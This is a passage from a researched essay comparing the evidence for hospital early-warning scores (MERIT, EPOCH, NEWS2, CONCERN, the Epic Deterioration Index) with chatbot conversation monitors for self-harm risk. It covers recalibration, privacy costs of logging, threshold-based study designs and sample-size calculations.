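*Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, describes when each level of adjustment is enough. If the predictions are all too high or too low, changing *a* may be enough. If they are also too extreme or too close to the average, *b* has to change as well. If the individual signals now mean something different, for example because the new chatbot is affectionate to everyone, the designers have to re-estimate the signals' weights. Larger adjustments need more data. At the 1% rate in the Ash audit, finding 100 true cases would mean reading about 10,000 random conversations. At five minutes each, that would take one person roughly 21 weeks, by which time the company may have released another model. A team could do it faster,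 and reading more of the high-scoring conversations would help, as long as the analysis corrected for the extra sampling.

### Withholding some alerts

Recalibration brings back the treatment paradox, because the observed risks already include the effect of the help given after alerts. The most direct solution is to withhold or delay the response to a random sample of alerts and record the outcomes. In the ward example, about 40% of the patients in that sample would deteriorate, which would show that the score still worked.

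Estimating that 40% deterioration rate to within 5 percentage points would require withholding about 370 alerts. About 148 of those patients would deteriorate, and timely help would have prevented half of these cases, or 74. Neither a hospital that believes its response works nor a company handling messages about suicide could defend withholding those alerts.

Withholding a response to an alert is easier to justify when the response is mild and nobody knows whether it helps. A company could, for instance, pick 5% of cases at random and wait a few turns before instructing the model to flatter the user less, while still responding as usual to every alert about self-harm or violence. It could also run a new monitor for a few weeks without acting on its alerts, and keep the old one in use so that no user loses help they would otherwise have had. But interventions prompted by the old monitor would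 still affect the new monitor's results.

### Keeping a log, and the privacy it costs

A company should record what it did about every alert. Balcarcel and colleagues note that if staff consistently follow a model's recommendations and its accuracy then appears to fall, the model may be succeeding. If staff mostly ignore the model, its success can't explain the drop. For a conversation monitor, a useful entry would include the score, the threshold, the versions of the chatbot and the detector, any change to the reply, and what a reviewer decided. The log alone wouldn't show why accuracy fell, since reviewers tend to act on the cases that look worst, but without it nobody can tell a false alert from one that helped prevent harm.

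Such a log also records people's worst moments. Tran and colleagues asked each participant to judge 30 short descriptions of ways to share ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent, making the conversations anonymous, and removing identifying details each made sharing clearly more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was advertising or assessing mental health. A company therefore can't assume that users will accept monitoring just because its purpose is good.

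All three safeguards can reduce the quality of the data. Truly anonymous records can't be matched to what later happened to the user, which is the information these monitors most lack. Removing names and places may also remove the detail that made a threat credible. Varadarajan and colleagues' results on escalation suggest that people with severe problems might be the least willing to consent. If so, a monitor recalibrated on volunteers will be least accurate for the people it is meant to protect. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for consent to long-term follow-up, have an independent body hold the key that links records to people, and use short-lived records without names for routine checks.

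It also matters how long each part of the record is kept. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that in one case a company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the safety scores for seven. For the last five of those years, a user could have a high risk score that nobody could check against the conversation.

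## Whether monitoring improves outcomes

A warning score can predict harm accurately without reducing it. In *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration in patients hospitalized* (2013), software flagged 2,353 ward patients as likely to deteriorate, and 10.4% of them died, compared with 1.2% of the 17,678 patients it didn't flag. The system sent a nurse an alert about each flagged patient in the intervention group but not in the control group. Flagged patients died or went to intensive care about as often in both groups.

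Alerting more skilled staff made no visible difference either. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis either sent alerts to the rapid response team or kept them hidden. With the alerts, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without. But the trial had only 571 patients, so it could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a halving of transfers.

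An alert saves a life only if every later step also works. Suppose 100 patients would die without extra help. If the score flags 80, staff respond in time to 70% of those, and the response saves a quarter of the patients it reaches, 14 survive. If staff respond in time to only 30%, 6 survive. A score with a sensitivity of 80% may therefore reduce deaths by too little for a trial to detect.

### Emergency teams and a score for children

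MERIT (Hillman et al., 2005), the first randomised trial of medical emergency teams, tested the response to deterioration more than its detection. Of 23 Australian hospitals, 12 chosen at random introduced a team and taught staff when to call it, while the other 11 carried on as before. After four months of preparation, the researchers counted events for six months. The trial found no benefit, and *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) discusses why.

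| Events per 1,000 admissions | With the new team | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.19 | 4.68 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Any of the three harms | 5.31 | 5.86 |

Emergency calls nearly tripled, but chance could easily explain all the differences in harm. One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. The team visited only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial was also too small. The researchers had calculated that 18 hospitals would be enough to detect a 30% reduction in harm, but harm was rarer than they expected and varied more between hospitals. They later estimated they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

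Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell over the course of the trial across the two groups of hospitals combined. A hospital that introduced a team and compared itself only with its own past could easily have credited the team with an improvement that was happening anyway. Chrysochoou and Gunn still think it "seems self-evident" that early treatment is better than late, and say staff at their hospital in Pittsburgh widely agree that the teams save lives. The staff may be right, but they can't see what would have happened without the teams.

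EPOCH, a trial of a warning score for children, had a similar problem with rare events. The trial randomised 21 hospitals in seven countries, and 10 introduced the score (Parshuram, Dryden-Palmer and colleagues, 2018, *Effect of a pediatric early warning system on all-cause mortality*). Among 144,539 discharges, the death rate was 1.93 per 1,000 with the score and 1.56 without it. After adjustment for each hospital's earlier death rate, the odds ratio was 1.01, or practically no difference. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.61 to 1.69, so the score could have cut the odds of death by more than a third or raised them by more than two-thirds. AHRQ PSNet (2018), an American patient-safety site, notes in its summary of the trial that the low death rate may have hidden a difference.

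The score seemed to get some children to intensive care sooner. Late admissions, in which a child was already seriously ill on arrival, occurred 0.50 times per 1,000 patient-days with the score and 0.84 without it, an adjusted reduction of 23%. The trial couldn't show that the score saved lives, but earlier admission is still a benefit if it spares children a crisis.

### Twenty studies of NEWS and NEWS2

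Most research on the standard British score has tested how well it predicts deterioration. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of whether patients do better when staff use the score, in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. They found 20 such studies, eight of them published only as conference abstracts, among 2,814 records. Seventeen compared a hospital or ward before and after it introduced the score, with no comparison group, and only one of the 20 was randomised.

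Pooling 11 studies gave an odds ratio for death of 0.79, or about 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Scott and colleagues rate the certainty as low, and the result depends heavily on the weakest studies. The before-and-after studies showed fewer deaths, but the randomised trial and the two other studies with comparison groups showed no difference. Without the conference abstracts, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.07. Some of the before-and-after studies compared different seasons, such as January to June with July to December, although more people die in winter.

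The largest study in the review covered 13 million patients in England and found an odds ratio of 1.0001. The comparison hospitals were using other warning scores, so the study shows only that NEWS saved no more lives than those scores did, not whether it saves lives compared with using no score.

The randomised trial of 69,656 patients in Belgium combined NEWS with a standard way for nurses to report concerns and four hours of training. This had no clear effect on unexpected deaths, and unplanned intensive care admissions were, if anything, more frequent with the score. In an American study of 85,322 patients, software alerted a nurse when NEWS reached 7. The alerts did not clearly change the combined rate of death and unplanned intensive care admission.

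Scott and colleagues suggest that the response may be the weak point, because staff often don't follow escalation rules. They found a larger reduction in deaths where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with a protocol for calling the emergency team. That fits their explanation, but most of these studies were also uncontrolled. The review supports continued use of NEWS2, partly because no study reported harm to patients. The lack of reported harm is only modestly reassuring, because most of the studies used designs that tend to make any new measure look good. A trial comparing NEWS2 with no score may no longer be possible in England, where hospitals have to use it.

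### CONCERN and the behaviour of worried nurses

The strongest evidence that a warning score can save lives comes from CONCERN, a score that doesn't depend mainly on vital signs. Developed at Columbia University and other American institutions, it estimates how worried nurses are from the way they document a patient's care. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them only every six. Another nurse may withhold a drug that slows the heart because a patient's pulse is 60 when it is usually 90. A pulse of 60 scores 0 on NEWS2, so only the nurse's decision reveals the problem.

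Every hour, the software scores the past 24 hours of a patient's records and shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. Doctors and nurses see the icon whenever they open their patient list, and can click on it to see the reasons for the score and how it has changed. The software doesn't interrupt anyone with an alarm.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system in 74 units of four hospitals. Half the units, chosen at random, displayed the system's icon for a year. The analysis included 60,893 hospital stays. Ethics boards allowed the trial without individual consent. The published version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

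| First event during the stay | With CONCERN | Without it | Adjusted change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher |

There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit slightly, because the units without CONCERN included 12 intensive care units and the units with it included only nine. The adjusted risk gives a figure closer to one in 300.

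The table includes only deaths that came before any other event. If a patient went to intensive care and died there a week later, the trial counted a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it could have lowered the number of deaths counted without preventing any. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 extra transfers and about 100 fewer deaths, so nearly all the extra patients sent to intensive care would have had to die there to account for the difference. A count of all deaths, including those after other events, would be a better test.

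Excluding patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events may also have biased the results. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such an order earlier, the exclusion may have removed more of the sickest patients from the CONCERN group.

Rossetti and colleagues also report that hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, but this should be 8.6%, based on both their ratio of 0.914 and their average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours. In Casey (2025), *How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, one of the developers says that 12% more people left hospital alive. The 12% can't be a share of patients, because fewer than 1% of stays in the trial ended in a death that the analysis counted. It may refer to how quickly patients went home.

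### Why CONCERN may have worked

CONCERN may have helped by telling some staff what others already knew. Nurses record their concerns, but colleagues rarely read those notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front. Electronic records have no such obvious way to attract attention, and the CONCERN icon partly replaces these signals.

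Epic's first sepsis model performed well only after staff already seemed to suspect sepsis. How serious that fault is depends on who receives the score. A score is useless if it only repeats a doctor's suspicion to the same doctor, but it may be very useful if it passes a nurse's suspicion to a doctor who is covering several wards. Tests of accuracy can't distinguish these cases because they don't measure who learns what from the score.

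There are other possible explanations. The developers say CONCERN can warn up to 42 hours earlier than other scores, which would leave more time to act. The whole team saw the icon, whereas the St. Louis systems alerted one nurse or one emergency team. The icon made no noise, so it couldn't cause alarm fatigue in the usual way. Staff evidently responded to it, since more patients went to intensive care. The trial can't separate these explanations because none of its units displayed an ordinary vital-signs score in the same way. The trial was also far larger than the 571-patient one, so it could detect effects that the smaller trial would have missed.

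### Patients just above and just below the threshold

Randomising wards is expensive, and many hospitals introduce a score without doing it. Comparing patients who triggered an alert with those who didn't would be misleading, because patients with alerts are sicker. In the 2013 trial, this comparison would have made the alerts appear to increase deaths.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* by comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold. Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, which runs from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the system alerted their nurse and doctor, who had to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. A patient who peaks at 64.9 is hardly different from one who peaks at 65.1, and small measurement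 errors help determine which side of the threshold each falls on, but only the second patient's team gets an alert. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the most likely reason.

The analysis, known as a regression discontinuity design, fits one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it. If *r*₋ and *r*₊ are the values the two lines reach at 65, then:

effect of the alert = *r*₊ − *r*₋

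For instance, if the lower line reaches 40% at the threshold and the upper line starts at 30%, the alert prevented the outcome in 10 of every 100 patients at the threshold.

Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points, or about 10 in every 100 patients. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it contained zero when Gallo and colleagues included patients more than 9 points from the threshold. Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise, so the study provides almost no evidence about mortality.

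As a check, Gallo and colleagues ran the same analysis on patients whose scores staff couldn't see because their unit hadn't started using the alerts or wasn't in the pilot. Outcomes did not clearly change at a score of 65, which supports the view that the alert caused the change in the main analysis.

Any system with a fixed threshold can use this method, often with records it already has, and nobody has to lose an alert for the sake of research. But it works only if people can't adjust the score to land on one side of the threshold and nothing else changes at that point. A computed rating with several decimal places suits the method much better than NEWS2, which comes in whole numbers. A patient who scores 5 on NEWS2 is noticeably sicker than one who scores 4, and habits such as recording a breathing rate of 20 instead of 21 could affect which side of the threshold a patient falls on. The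 result applies only to people near the threshold, so a study of alerts at 65 wouldn't show even a large benefit to someone who reaches 90.

### The same index in 11 New Jersey hospitals

Doctors at Robert Wood Johnson University Hospital and its parent health system led a more recent study of the Epic index, published in *NEJM AI*. The study covered 23,132 patients. When a patient reached the top risk category, an automatic alert went to the rapid response team. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced in July that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced the index.

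These results come from comparing patients before and after the change, so they have the weakness that MERIT revealed. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for how ill the patients were, so part of the improvement came from having less severely ill patients. Also, if staff measured patients more often once the alerts began, more people with a brief abnormal reading could have entered the high-risk category, which would lower that category's death rate even if nobody's treatment improved.

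Still, an 18% reduction is plausible, and the announcement describes changes that could have caused it. The hospitals trained staff, refined the alerts at one site before extending them to the rest, and sent them directly to people with critical care skills. The share of high-risk stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" with the benefit. The index was among the less accurate scores in the Yale comparison, so if using it did save lives, a hospital with a mediocre score may gain more from improving its response than from buying a better score.

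### Escalations are a poor measure of success

Researchers in the CONCERN trial interpreted 25% more transfers to intensive care as a sign that staff were acting sooner. At Stanford, researchers interpreted a fall in transfers and emergency calls as a sign that staff had prevented deterioration. In New Jersey, they interpreted a rise in emergency calls as an improvement. Each interpretation is reasonable, but a change in either direction can then look like success. Staff decide when to transfer a patient or call the team, so these numbers partly measure what staff do rather than how patients fare. Researchers need at least one outcome that doesn't depend on the decision to escalate, such as death, disability or the patient's own account some weeks later.

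A company that monitors conversations could make the same mistake by measuring success by the number of helpline messages, notices to relatives or police referrals. A rise in these numbers shows that the system is active, but it doesn't show whether anyone is better off.

### What is known about conversations

So far, most of the evidence for conversation monitors concerns only the chatbot's next reply. Sword Health's system improved replies to simulated patients, and OpenAI reports better replies on difficult test conversations when ChatGPT can use notes from earlier chats. No published study has shown that monitoring reduced later self-harm, violence, delusions or dependence among real users.

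The closest clinical evidence comes from psychotherapy, where risk also shows in what people report about themselves. According to the review by de Jong and colleagues, clients do slightly better on average when software warns therapists that a client is not on track. These therapists are trained, know the client and will probably see them within a week or two. A short message to an untrained friend would probably not have a much larger effect, though the friend may be able to visit the same evening.

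A monitor also can't help people it doesn't reach. NPR reported in September 2026 that Trusted Contact is hard to find in ChatGPT. Suppose 10,000 users are at serious risk and 5% have named a contact. If software flags 80% of those 500 people, reviewers confirm 75% of the flags, and half of the contacts get in touch within a day, 150 people hear from their contact in that time. A perfect detector would raise that to about 188, while getting 10% of users to name a contact would raise it to 300 with the original detector. With numbers like these, making the feature easier to find would help more people than years of work on the detector.

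### A study that a company could run

OpenAI and its competitors have enough users to run better outcome studies than most hospitals can. A threshold study would be the easiest to start. If a company sends a case to human reviewers when a user's risk score reaches 0.50, it could follow people who scored just under 0.50 and people who scored just over it for three months. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would show the effect of sending a case to review, including any notice to a relative that followed.

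The company should use each person's score at a fixed time, such as the end of their first week in the study. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score during the hospital stay, but an alert could have changed that score by prompting treatment. This problem would be more serious in a conversation, where the monitor can change the chatbot's next reply.

Another option is a staggered rollout. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* is a protocol for introducing the Epic index in steps across six medical units of an American hospital, with the units still waiting as a comparison. A company could similarly introduce a new safeguard to a randomly chosen tenth of its users each month. Everyone would eventually get it, and nobody would lose a safeguard they already had. Users who have the safeguard should always be compared with those still waiting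 in the same month, since the effect of a new model release could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the monitor.

Companies can also randomise individual users, whereas hospitals usually have to randomise whole wards because staff can't easily ignore an alert for every second patient. That makes a large difference to the size of the study. If outcomes within a group are correlated by an amount *ρ*, and each group has *m* people, a trial needs more participants by a factor of:

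1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 1,000 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.005, the factor is about 6. This is partly why MERIT would have needed so many hospitals.

Even with individual randomisation, rare outcomes require enormous numbers. Let *p*₁ be the rate of harm without the monitor and *p*₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

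*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The table assumes that the monitor prevents one-fifth of the harm over a year. The rates for suicide and repeated self-harm are the ones used earlier for suicide prediction, and the 1% rate is invented.

| Outcome | Rate without the monitor | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 3.5 million |
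| Suicide among people an algorithm flags | 0.1% | 353,000 |
| A harm that affects one user in 100 | 1% | 35,000 |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 1,900 |

A threshold study needs even more people, because it can use only those with scores near the threshold. The Stanford study started with almost 10,000 patients and still got a very wide interval around its estimate. Only a large company, or several companies together, could run a threshold study that measures deaths. OpenAI could at least find enough participants, since it estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

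A smaller study could use a questionnaire about distress, sleep and contact with other people, sent one month and three months later. Detecting a small improvement, a tenth of a standard deviation, would take about 1,600 people in each group. But the people harmed most may be the least likely to answer. Hospital trials seldom have this problem because hospitals already record deaths and transfers. The company would therefore also need permission to check health records for emergency visits and deaths.

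Researchers should ask for that permission before anyone's score reaches the threshold. If they asked afterwards, people whose relatives had just received an alarming message might refuse more often than others, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. The ethics boards' waiver for CONCERN would be a weak precedent, because showing a doctor an icon about a patient already in the hospital's care is much less intrusive than contacting someone's sister about a private conversation. A waiver might be reasonable for a study that only makes the chatbot's replies more careful.

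Because users opt in to Trusted Contact, a trial of it could avoid part of this difficulty. OpenAI could show a random half of its adult users a clear invitation to name a contact and leave the menu unchanged for the rest, who could still find the feature themselves. This would quickly show how much poor visibility limits the feature's use, but it would be a much weaker test of whether the feature prevents harm. If 10% of invited users named a contact, compared with 1% of the others, the invitation would have changed what only 9 in 100 users did, and any benefit would be averaged over the whole group. The trial would then need more than 120 times as many users as one in which everyone in one group had a contact and nobody in the other did.
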